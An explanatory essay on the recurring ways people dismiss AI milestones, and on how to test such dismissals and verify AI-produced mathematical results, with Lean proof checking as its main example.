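# Dismissals of AI research milestones and how to assess them

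## The recurring ways of dismissing AI achievements

When a computer program does something thought to be difficult, some people usually argue that the feat shows little. They say that the task was easier than it looked, that people did the real work, or that the program has no mind and so cannot have done what it appears to have done. Such arguments are about as old as the computer, and some of them were right.

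One case from July 2026 involves several of these arguments. On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture, which took its general form in 1939, concerns functions built from polynomials (expressions such as x²y + 3z) that move the points of a space to new positions. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or compresses space near each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function must send every point back to where it started. Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a function in three dimensions that meets this condition but cannot be reversed. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called this probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played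 a significant role, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, told Mashable that the result "tells us essentially nothing" beyond the fact that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people can. He said he would have expected AI to manage this kind of thing. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* includes his remarks.

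The remark about checking polynomials concerns how the program got its answer. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counted the conditions the function has to meet. Its degree is seven, so its determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the function's three polynomials have 360 to adjust. Because the conditions far outnumber the adjustable coefficients, Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such an example. This is evidence against blind enumeration, but it doesn't rule out a guided search. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* describes the find roughly that way, as learned intuition combined with a great deal of computation.

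Blumberg's second complaint, which counting coefficients can't answer, was that a bare answer teaches nothing. He gave the example of Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet reading "Cancer can be cured." You would want to learn something from the answer. He also told Mashable that the counterexample was a significant achievement for AI in mathematics, which is easy to miss when people quote only his sharper remarks.

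A *milestone* here is an AI result that its makers or others present as showing a new level of ability. A *dismissal* is a public argument that a milestone shows little or nothing about what AI can do. Blumberg's remark about machines and polynomials is a *capability claim*, a statement about what a system can or cannot do, which evidence can refute. His remark about the tablet is closer to a *value claim*, a statement about what is worth doing or admiring, which a new AI result alone cannot refute.

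### Models, proofs and Lean

Claude Fable 5 is a *large language model*. Developers first train such a model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and reason through problems. It writes its output a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything written so far. It can also run other software while it works.

The Jacobian conjecture was an *open problem*, a stated question with no known published answer. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* lists the well-known twentieth-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among those whose claimed proofs contained errors.

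A *counterexample* is a single case that shows a general statement to be false. Alpöge's is short enough to print:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that F has an inverse. But F sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm this by hand. At the second point, 1+xy equals −1/2, the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two outputs are zero.

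Most results are harder to check than that. A *proof* is a chain of steps, each of which follows by logic from earlier steps or from results already proved, and some proofs run to hundreds of pages. *Lean* is a programming language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person must still confirm that this *formal statement* is the question mathematicians originally asked. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked Alpöge's function in Isabelle, a rival to Lean, in an entry dated the day of his announcement.

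### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Accounts of its history rely mostly on two quotations, both of which are usually repeated inaccurately.

Pamela McCorduck described the first in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). Each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking." Daring Fireball (2016) quotes McCorduck's sentence in its usual form, without its beginning. Willison (2024) quotes it in full, starting with "There is superstition about creativity, and for that matter, about thinking in every sense". Without that opening, an accusation of superstition reads as a neutral remark about history. Many writers also cite the second edition of 2004, which makes the observation look twenty-five years more recent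 than it is.

The other saying is by Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at the Xerox PARC laboratory. It is usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler corrects this in *CV*, a page on his website, where he says his words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The popular version is a joke about what gets labelled AI, while Tesler's was about how people see themselves. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. The wording still varies. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, gives it as "AI is whatever a machine can't do", a definition that would leave the field with no achievements.

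McCorduck and Tesler both treat the habit as a prejudice, but it can be read more charitably. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, points out that most AI systems are built for one task and often perform it without anything like general intelligence. In people, skill at chess tends to accompany other mental abilities, so chess looked like a fair test of those abilities. Then a program played superb chess and could do nothing else. People who concluded that chess had been a poor test were learning from the evidence. The AI effect is a pattern in how people respond to milestones, so pointing it out does not show that a particular response is mistaken.

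### The forms a dismissal takes

Most dismissals take one of seven forms. The first is that *the result is wrong*. In November 2026 Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in it the next day. Two days later, according to *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026), an online critic was still insisting that the code did not prove the hypothesis. Some accounts with large followings had been reposting the critic's claims from early on.

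Critics also dismiss a result by saying it was already known. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. SoylentNews reports that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and that most of the posts about it disappeared. Bloom's dismissal was correct, and he knew enough to make it on his own.

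Other critics accept the answer but argue that the problem *was obscure or easy*. After an OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's questions about distances between points in May 2026, The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* suggested that the problem might be uniquely easy, and noted that a mathematician had reproduced the result with a model already on sale. A related argument is that *the result was within human reach*. Mathematicians had been closing in on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, when OpenAI announced one in September 2026. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, and Martin Hairer of the Swiss university EPFL told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed it would be the next of the seven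 to be solved.

Some people dismiss an AI achievement as *really human work*, which is an argument about credit. Hernández-Orallo applies it to chess, where one can say that the research team behind IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, raises the same question about Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours and built on a long line of human research.

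Blumberg's comment on polynomials is an example of the dismissal that *it is mere search or statistics*. The last form is that the machine *lacks a special human quality*, and people often say this before there is any particular result to dismiss. In January 2026 the Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy said that quality was embodiment. He told The Indian Express in *The pattern seeker* that much human intelligence comes from having a body in the world, and "That is where AI is going to always fall down." By saying "always", he goes beyond describing present systems and makes a forecast.

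Some replies sound like these dismissals but make no claim about AI's ability. Quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but have nothing to do with mountaineering. She grants that AI proved the hypothesis. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics objected to OpenAI's mass release of results that October because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian who sent him pages of strange new identities. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny in *After Math* that AI solved Navier–Stokes, because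 they define a solution as requiring a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. A reader can accept that definition and still think the model did something remarkable.

Some objections to claimed AI achievements are correct, though impatience with them is understandable. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti lists things people tell themselves about AI and mathematics, calls each a "cope", and dismisses moving the goalposts in one line as "Obvious and not worth addressing." A reader who had dismissed Bloom's objection the same way in October 2025 would have kept believing that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems.

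### Turing's objectors

Objections to machine intelligence were catalogued by Alan Turing before AI had achieved much. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanging typed messages tries to tell a machine from a person. He also answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One was theological. Another, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, held that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so one had better hope that they could not exist. Others appealed to consciousness, or to Ada Lovelace's remark a century earlier that a computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

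The objection closest to present-day dismissals is the one Turing called "arguments from various disabilities". Its proponents grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but say that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and doing something really new. He observed that people seldom supported these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for even a slightly different one. He attributed many of the limitations to the tiny memories of the machines then in existence, so those machines were a poor guide to what machines with large memories could do.

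Experts have made the same inference. In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes, explaining the new Millennium Prize Problems, said that they "are totally inaccessible to computers". This was a sound judgement about the computers he had seen. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* presents his remark alongside the Navier–Stokes result.

Turing also anticipated the AI effect, some twenty years before Tesler. He wrote that describing how a machine might do something machines supposedly cannot do would not impress people much, because they think any mechanical method must be "really rather base". He was too hopeful about how soon this attitude would fade. According to *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis, he expected that within fifty years the general public would speak without qualms of machines thinking.

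### Crediting a program with too much

People also overestimate AI programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what the user typed and turning them back as questions. Users formed attachments to it, and some believed that it understood them. The tendency to credit a program with feelings or comprehension it lacks is now called the *ELIZA effect*. It troubled Weizenbaum enough that he wrote a book against it in 1976. People who knew the technology well made a loosely similar mistake in OpenAI's announcement about the Erdős problems, when they presented the results of a literature search by GPT-5 as a set of discoveries.

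Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, argues that both errors have a single source. He starts from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that awareness is what this model feels like. People therefore experience their own intelligence as awareness and cannot easily picture one without the other. They also project awareness onto nearly everything, including puppets. With a puppet or ELIZA this is harmless, because the audience knows it is not aware and can enjoy the pretence. But when a machine behaves intelligently, calling it intelligent seems to imply that it is aware. Users are sure that it is not, so they deny that it is intelligent.

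If this ingenious account is right, denial should be rare while machines are weak and common once they are strong. Krašovec maintains that this is what happened, but he gives no counts, and some of the history doesn't fit. The critics McCorduck describes, in a passage Krašovec himself quotes, were responding to programs that played checkers. Turing's objectors were responding to machines that could do even less.

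His main case is the game of Go. Before DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, writers said that Go demanded something like artistic intuition. Afterwards, the critic James Bridle classed Go as a narrow puzzle, Kate Crawford described AlphaGo's play as "statistical analysis at scale", and Meredith Broussard wrote that the program was not intelligent because it had no consciousness. But he quotes different people before and after the match, so the quotes don't show that anyone changed their standards. A worry about awareness also doesn't explain why Bloom objected to the Erdős claim, or why anyone would call a problem easy.

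Krašovec is more convincing when he addresses the arguments themselves. A program's lack of awareness doesn't imply a lack of intelligence unless intelligence is defined to require awareness. Calling AlphaGo's play statistics doesn't settle whether it is intelligent either, since Lee Sedol's play, he notes, was billions of neurons firing. But Krašovec's own definition of intelligence, the ability to make autonomous and effective decisions in response to an environment, is also a choice, and a critic who rejects it won't be persuaded by how well AlphaGo satisfies it.

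### Milestones from 1997 to 2026

The milestones below have all drawn replies of these kinds.

- May 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go, about a decade earlier than many computer scientists had expected.
- July 2025: AI models solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.
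- May 2026: an OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, on how often one distance can occur among points in a plane; Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, treats this as the first sign that something big was happening.
- September 8, 2026: OpenAI announces its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.
- October 6, 2026: OpenAI releases more than 350 mathematical findings at once, as reported by Roberts, in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*.
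- November 20, 2026: Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found.

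## Turning a dismissal into a claim that evidence can test

A reader has to work out what a dismissal claims before looking for evidence about it. In February 1996, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the first game of a match it went on to lose. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying that it is possible to "bypass deep thinking" in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings. Hofstadter granted that the moves were good but denied that thinking had produced them, so his claim is about the *cause* of the result. To test it, you would look at how the program works and what happens when someone changes the task.

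Hofstadter also made a claim about *future results*. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone, which only later programs could test. In a magazine profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" and complained that it revealed nothing about how people play. That objection is about the *worth* of the result, so a stronger chess program would not answer it.

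Nobody in the 1996 article disputed the result, since the score was public. The online critic, however, disputed a result by denying that Alpöge's code proved the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence in that case is the code and other people's checks of it.

People often answer one of these claims with evidence about another. If someone says that a program merely searched, showing that its proof is correct doesn't answer the objection, because a search can find a correct proof. A claim about worth is a value claim, and the other three are capability claims. But a claim about cause becomes a capability claim only when the critic adds what the system will therefore be unable to do, which critics often leave out.

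### Naming what the system should fail at

One way to make a dismissal testable is to rewrite it as "if this is right, the system should fail at X", and to name X before anyone tests the system on it. Three common dismissals show the benefits and drawbacks of this method.

If a system is "just pattern matching", it should fail when the familiar cues disappear but the problem stays the same. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give a useful example in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*: "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." A program can work out what was going fast merely from the fact that "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear together. If the racecar is replaced with a delivery truck, most of that help is gone, yet people find the question just as easy. A program that relied on the association should now do little better than guess. The testable claim drops the word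 "just", which suggests that using patterns at all is disqualifying. Little is lost, because that standard would disqualify people too. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who had worked on chess programs since the 1950s, told the same newspaper in 1996 that human thought consists partly of "a great capacity for recognition".

"It's a toy problem" can mean that a method works only on the small or familiar version of a task. If so, the system should fail on new or full-sized versions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition where this happened. In 2016, six systems tried to work out what pronouns referred to in 60 new passages. Most of the entrants had given their systems only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, and those systems did no better than chance. People also call a problem a toy when they think it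 doesn't matter. The testable version of the claim rightly leaves out that meaning because it is a value claim.

"It's not real thinking" is the hardest of the three to rewrite. Soon after the 1996 match, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, offered some good candidates for X in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. If thinking about chess includes the ability to answer such questions, Deep Blue did not think about chess. Present-day language models answer both easily, so anyone making the same complaint about them needs a different X.

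Some critics would refuse to name any behaviour that would show a machine can think. The philosopher John Searle told the newspaper that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried that its wife was bored by the length of the games. If a machine could pass every test of behaviour and still not think in Searle's sense, no such test can settle whether it thinks. The question of consciousness remains, but critics who hold this view cannot use that view alone to predict what the machine will be unable to do.

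### When a change of standard is sound

After a system passes a test, critics often say the test was poor and propose another. Their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Changing the standard is justified if the critics would have accepted the reason for the change before the result came in, can say what would meet the new standard, and apply it to people too.

The timing requirement is meant to catch reasons that people invent just to dismiss a new result. Critics don't need to have published their reason in advance, though it helps, but they must say what would meet the new standard. Otherwise, no result could count against their claim. Comparing machines with people exposes standards that almost no one meets, such as having an idea that doesn't build on earlier ones.

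### Hofstadter on chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis recalled finding this far-fetched even in 1979, and judged that events had "thoroughly disproved" it. By 1996 Hofstadter agreed, saying that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realized it didn't.

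Douglas Hofstadter's decision to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence holds up fairly well, even though it looks like moving the goalposts. His reason was that a machine with no general intelligence had reached the level of the world champion. In 1979 he had said that this could not happen, so he would presumably have agreed then that such a machine would show chess did not need general intelligence. The Spokesman-Review attributes his change of mind to a decade of progress by computers, so it was not a sudden reaction to one game. He also admitted the mistake, telling a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong".

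Hofstadter's new standard is less satisfactory because part of it can't be tested. He now considered chess a lesser pursuit than music and literature, which he thought required a soul. Listeners can judge whether a computer has written music "at an artistic level", as he put it, but nobody can say what would show that it had a soul. There was already some evidence that a computer could meet the musical part of the standard. In the spring of 1995, he had come across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, a program written by the composer David Cope. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, Hofstadter recalls playing it several times with growing confusion. He thought it "was not emotionally empty", and would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. Later, at the Eastman School of Music, he asked an audience to tell a little-known Chopin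 mazurka from one by EMI, and many of the faculty mixed them up.

Hofstadter also seems to have treated people and machines differently. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker even though chess did not require deep thought. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a reason for such a difference. A person has to learn chess with a general ability that also serves for other things, while a chess program may owe its skill to its engineers. A single criterion, how the player acquired the skill, can therefore give different verdicts on Kasparov and Deep Blue. This reason does not cover the music case, because Hofstadter would have credited the imaginary graduate student with an expressive piece without first asking for evidence of a soul.

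So Hofstadter was right to demote chess, but a machine could meet only half of the standard he put in its place. He did not hold on to that standard forever. In a 2023 interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said it was traumatic to watch his core beliefs start to collapse, and named Kasparov's defeat as one of the causes.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

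The second case is a test whose designers came to think it proved less than they had hoped. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it as a replacement for Turing's imitation game and named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in 1972. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

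The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks which of the two things the pronoun refers to. A rule such as "choose the last noun" is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. People score about 95%. Levesque and colleagues called the test "Google-proof" because they expected that access to a huge amount of English text would not help much. They made a strong and a weak claim about what passing would show. The strong claim was that anything that answered correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense we reserve for people. They preferred the weak claim, that it was behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

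Progress was slow and then very fast. The best system in the 2016 competition scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to do better than chance on the original collection reached 57.1% in 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1%.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence". Two of the coauthors, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped design the challenge. The conclusion rested partly on flaws in the questions. Other researchers had found that word associations gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%). In one, the reader must decide whether a fallen tree or the roof it hit has to be "repaired", a word associated with roofs.

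That flaw is real but far too small to explain the scores. A program that got all 37 right by association and guessed the other 236 would expect about 155 correct answers, or 57%. The system that scored 90.1% got 246. Even if it owed all 37 to association, it got at least 209 of the remaining 236 right, which is 89%. A critic therefore needs a further explanation. Elazar and colleagues, whose work the 2022 paper describes, also blamed lax scoring and the leaking of relevant knowledge from the models' huge training texts. When they changed the task, the training and the scoring to correct for these problems, the scores of the models then available dropped significantly.

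The designers had mostly accepted these reasons beforehand. From the start, their rules excluded sentences that simple association could solve. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would beat the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. The following year another researcher, Craig Boutilier, asked whether a pass would by itself convince the designers that a system was intelligent. A critic who objects only that the winning systems were statistical has a weaker case, because Levesque and colleagues had written that if statistical methods over large collections of text worked better, "so be it". A page later, though, they added that statistics without any world knowledge or reasoning would go against the spirit of the test.

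Elazar's corrected version is a good replacement because a model can pass it. Another is to make systems explain their choices, as Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013. In 2022, models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation. The 2022 paper's broader claim, that "commonsense reasoning" remains unsolved, is much harder to disprove. It rests on a list of failures by speech transcribers, vision systems and robots of the time. Davis had collected 157 tests of common sense, but the paper doesn't specify which of them a system would have to pass. The paper also came out before ChatGPT, so its list is a poor guide to present systems.

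The designers wanted sentences so natural that a reader would not notice the ambiguity. People who resolve a pronoun without noticing may explain their choice badly afterwards, so anyone who requires explanations from a machine should also collect them from people and mark both in the same way. Marking would be harder than before because, as *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* warns, free-form explanations would probably introduce their own ambiguity.

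### Seeing the subject up close

The Winograd designers discovered their test's flaws largely by building it and watching systems pass it. Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, made a general argument from this sort of experience after OpenAI's unit distance result in May 2026. He admitted to "human cope" and said the goalposts were moving fast, but he thought there was also a legitimate reason to move them, because subjects turn out to be much more complicated up close. "An AI intellectual contribution" sounds like one thing until you ask how much prompting it took, whether anybody had paid the problem much attention before, and whether earlier models could have made it.

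Hoel borrows the idea from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Toner argues that "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, covers a fuzzy set of related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, every AI system was far from meeting any definition of it, so it pointed in a useful direction. Today's systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, partly because their abilities are so uneven, and serious people have announced that AGI is here while others put it a decade or more away. Toner advises dropping the term and naming a specific milestone, such as AI research that runs with no human help, or AI that no longer needs people for its energy and chips.

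Offering a new standard matters more than giving up the old one. Toner replaces a vague standard with ones that a system could clearly meet, while someone who only repeats that things look different up close gives up a standard without replacing it.

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he identified intelligence with the latter. Developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, so a high score shows little unless you know what went into it. No single task can therefore demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new ones. He published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, meant to rely only on knowledge close to what people are born with, so that people and machines could take the same test.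 His proposal meets the conditions for a sound change about as well as anything in the field, because he published his reason before the recent milestones, there is a score to beat, and people take the test too.

Still, Chollet's argument supports fewer dismissals than people suppose. He grants that skill is the right thing to measure when the goal is to do the task. If you want a proof or a working drug, the result is the same however much training data the system needed. His argument is a reason to doubt that a system that proved one theorem could quickly learn anything, but not that it can prove similar theorems.

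The name of a program or test can lead people to assume, without noticing, that a machine has the ability named. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revives a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976 about programmers who labelled part of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Mitchell applies this to tests with names such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Machines beat the human scores on several of these tests, which usually came from workers hired online, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of these abilities, and many allowed shortcuts. McDermott's remedy also works on the Winograd challenge, where "shows common sense" becomes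 "picked the right one of two nouns in 246 of 273 short sentences". Failures should be described in the same way, because failing a test may not show a lack of the ability it is named after.

### Standards that only move away

Any of these arguments can become uninformative about the machine if each pass leads to a harder test and counts for nothing, because then no result can count against the dismissal. Davis came close to this in 1996. He took Kasparov's win over Deep Blue as proof that Hofstadter had been "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, found Deep Blue's weakness and exploited it. But he added that even if a later program overcame this ability, "the essential point remains". Deep Blue won the next year. If Kasparov's win was evidence for the power of abstraction, his defeat had to be some evidence against its importance, at least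 in chess.

If failing a test counts as evidence against an ability, passing it must count as evidence for that ability, whatever the exact probabilities. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system has some ability. Systems with the ability pass a certain test 95% of the time, and systems without it pass 30% of the time by using shortcuts. If this system fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises to 44%, which a critic can fairly say is far from proof. A better test would give stronger evidence. If systems without the ability passed only 5% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 83%.

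*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has this problem. It cites the nearly flat trend in GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, but also says that no score, even 100%, would show that a system is AGI. These positions are consistent if any AGI could solve the puzzles but some lesser systems could too. But anyone who argues from low scores has to drop the argument when the scores rise, and GPT models' scores have since risen.

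### What motives can and cannot show

Many people have reasons to want a particular answer. Turing thought the wish to believe in human superiority would be strong among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) quotes that remark and describes a case in which librarians had such a reason. In the 1960s, the Cranfield experiments compared ways of indexing documents for retrieval. Indexes that a machine could make from only the words in each document beat those of expert librarians. The researchers reported that the results "seem to offend against every canon on which we were trained as librarians". Their dismay would have been a good reason to recheck the figures, but it had no bearing on which index found more of the right documents.

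The Intrinsic Perspective ends its argument by remarking that there are enough neglected problems to keep AI companies supplied with discoveries until their IPOs, when they first sell shares to the public. A company preparing for an IPO has a motive to publish its successes and may keep quiet about its failures. That is a reason to ask how many problems it tried and how much help the model had, but the company's motive has no bearing on whether a proof is correct.

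Arguing from motive also leads to odd results when people with different motives agree. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* notes that the industry began to back away from the term AGI once enormous sums depended on reaching it, and that in August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "not a super useful term". Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but Toner, who had no such product to sell, came to much the same view. If Altman's interest were enough to make his statement false, Toner's would have to be false too.

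A claim deserves a little extra weight when it goes against the interests of the person making it. Kocijan built the first system to do much better than chance on the Winograd challenge, and was later first author on a paper arguing that such success showed little. Hofstadter told the newspaper in 1996 that music written at an artistic level by a computer would be "a terrible thing", so he had a strong reason to dismiss EMI. But by his own account he thought it would be "cowardly and dishonest" to call the program trivial, and he phoned Cope to ask how it worked.

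## Checking whether the result is correct and new

Before anyone argues about what an AI result means, someone needs to check whether it is correct and whether it had already been published. A model hasn't solved a problem if its proof is false. If the proof was already published, the model may have worked it out itself, or may only have found or remembered it.

Checking a proof used to mean asking experts to read it, and they could not always verify a long one. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees were only 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took until 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean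 Theorem Prover*, estimates that this took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People can now reasonably ask for such a check of any major AI proof, though they need to know what it covers.

### What Lean checks

Lean uses two programs to check a proof. A large outer program translates what a person or an AI has written, including any shortcuts, into very small logical steps. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks each step against fixed rules. Even if the outer program makes a mistake, the kernel will accept a bad proof only if it has a fault itself, so it doesn't matter much who or what wrote the proof.

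The kernel starts from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, but an author can add more, and a proof will pass even if its own conclusion has been added as an axiom. An author can also mark a gap in a proof with "sorry", which Lean treats as another assumption. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and this list is one of the first things to ask for. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted that an added axiom might sometimes be reasonable, for instance in place of an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust.

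*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), a paper by the company Axiom Math, extends Alpöge and Claude's method to a wider family of functions. It uses three results from the literature without proving them again, and its Lean code checks only that the new theorems follow from those three. The computer check therefore establishes the theorems only on the assumption that the three published results are correct.

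Lean's kernel has had faults too, including a recent one that could have let a false proof through. A second checker guards against this. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. But every checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

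### Comparing the formal statement with the question

On November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on his blog, Xena. The post lists four questions to ask about any theorem described as checked in Lean. Does the formal statement match the original one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors? Does the code prove that exact formal statement? Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Computers can do nearly all the work of answering the last three, but the first needs a person who understands both the mathematics and the code.

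Buzzard gives the example of a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI asked to prove or disprove it could disprove it in one line, and the checkers would rightly accept the disproof. Someone might then incautiously announce that AI had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

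Mistakes of this kind turned up on Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old engineering student in France launched on November 26, 2026. Volunteers connect their own AI agents to the site, the agents pick from tens of thousands of problems, and Lean checks their submissions. By the following Monday, the site reported 2,616 solved problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* says the site's activity page also records cases in which agents produced valid proofs for wrongly formulated questions, because the problem had been mistranslated. The site has separate categories for misstated problems, results that were already known and proofs awaiting review, so the total is not a count of new discoveries. But each entry can be looked up, so there is no need to dismiss the whole collection.

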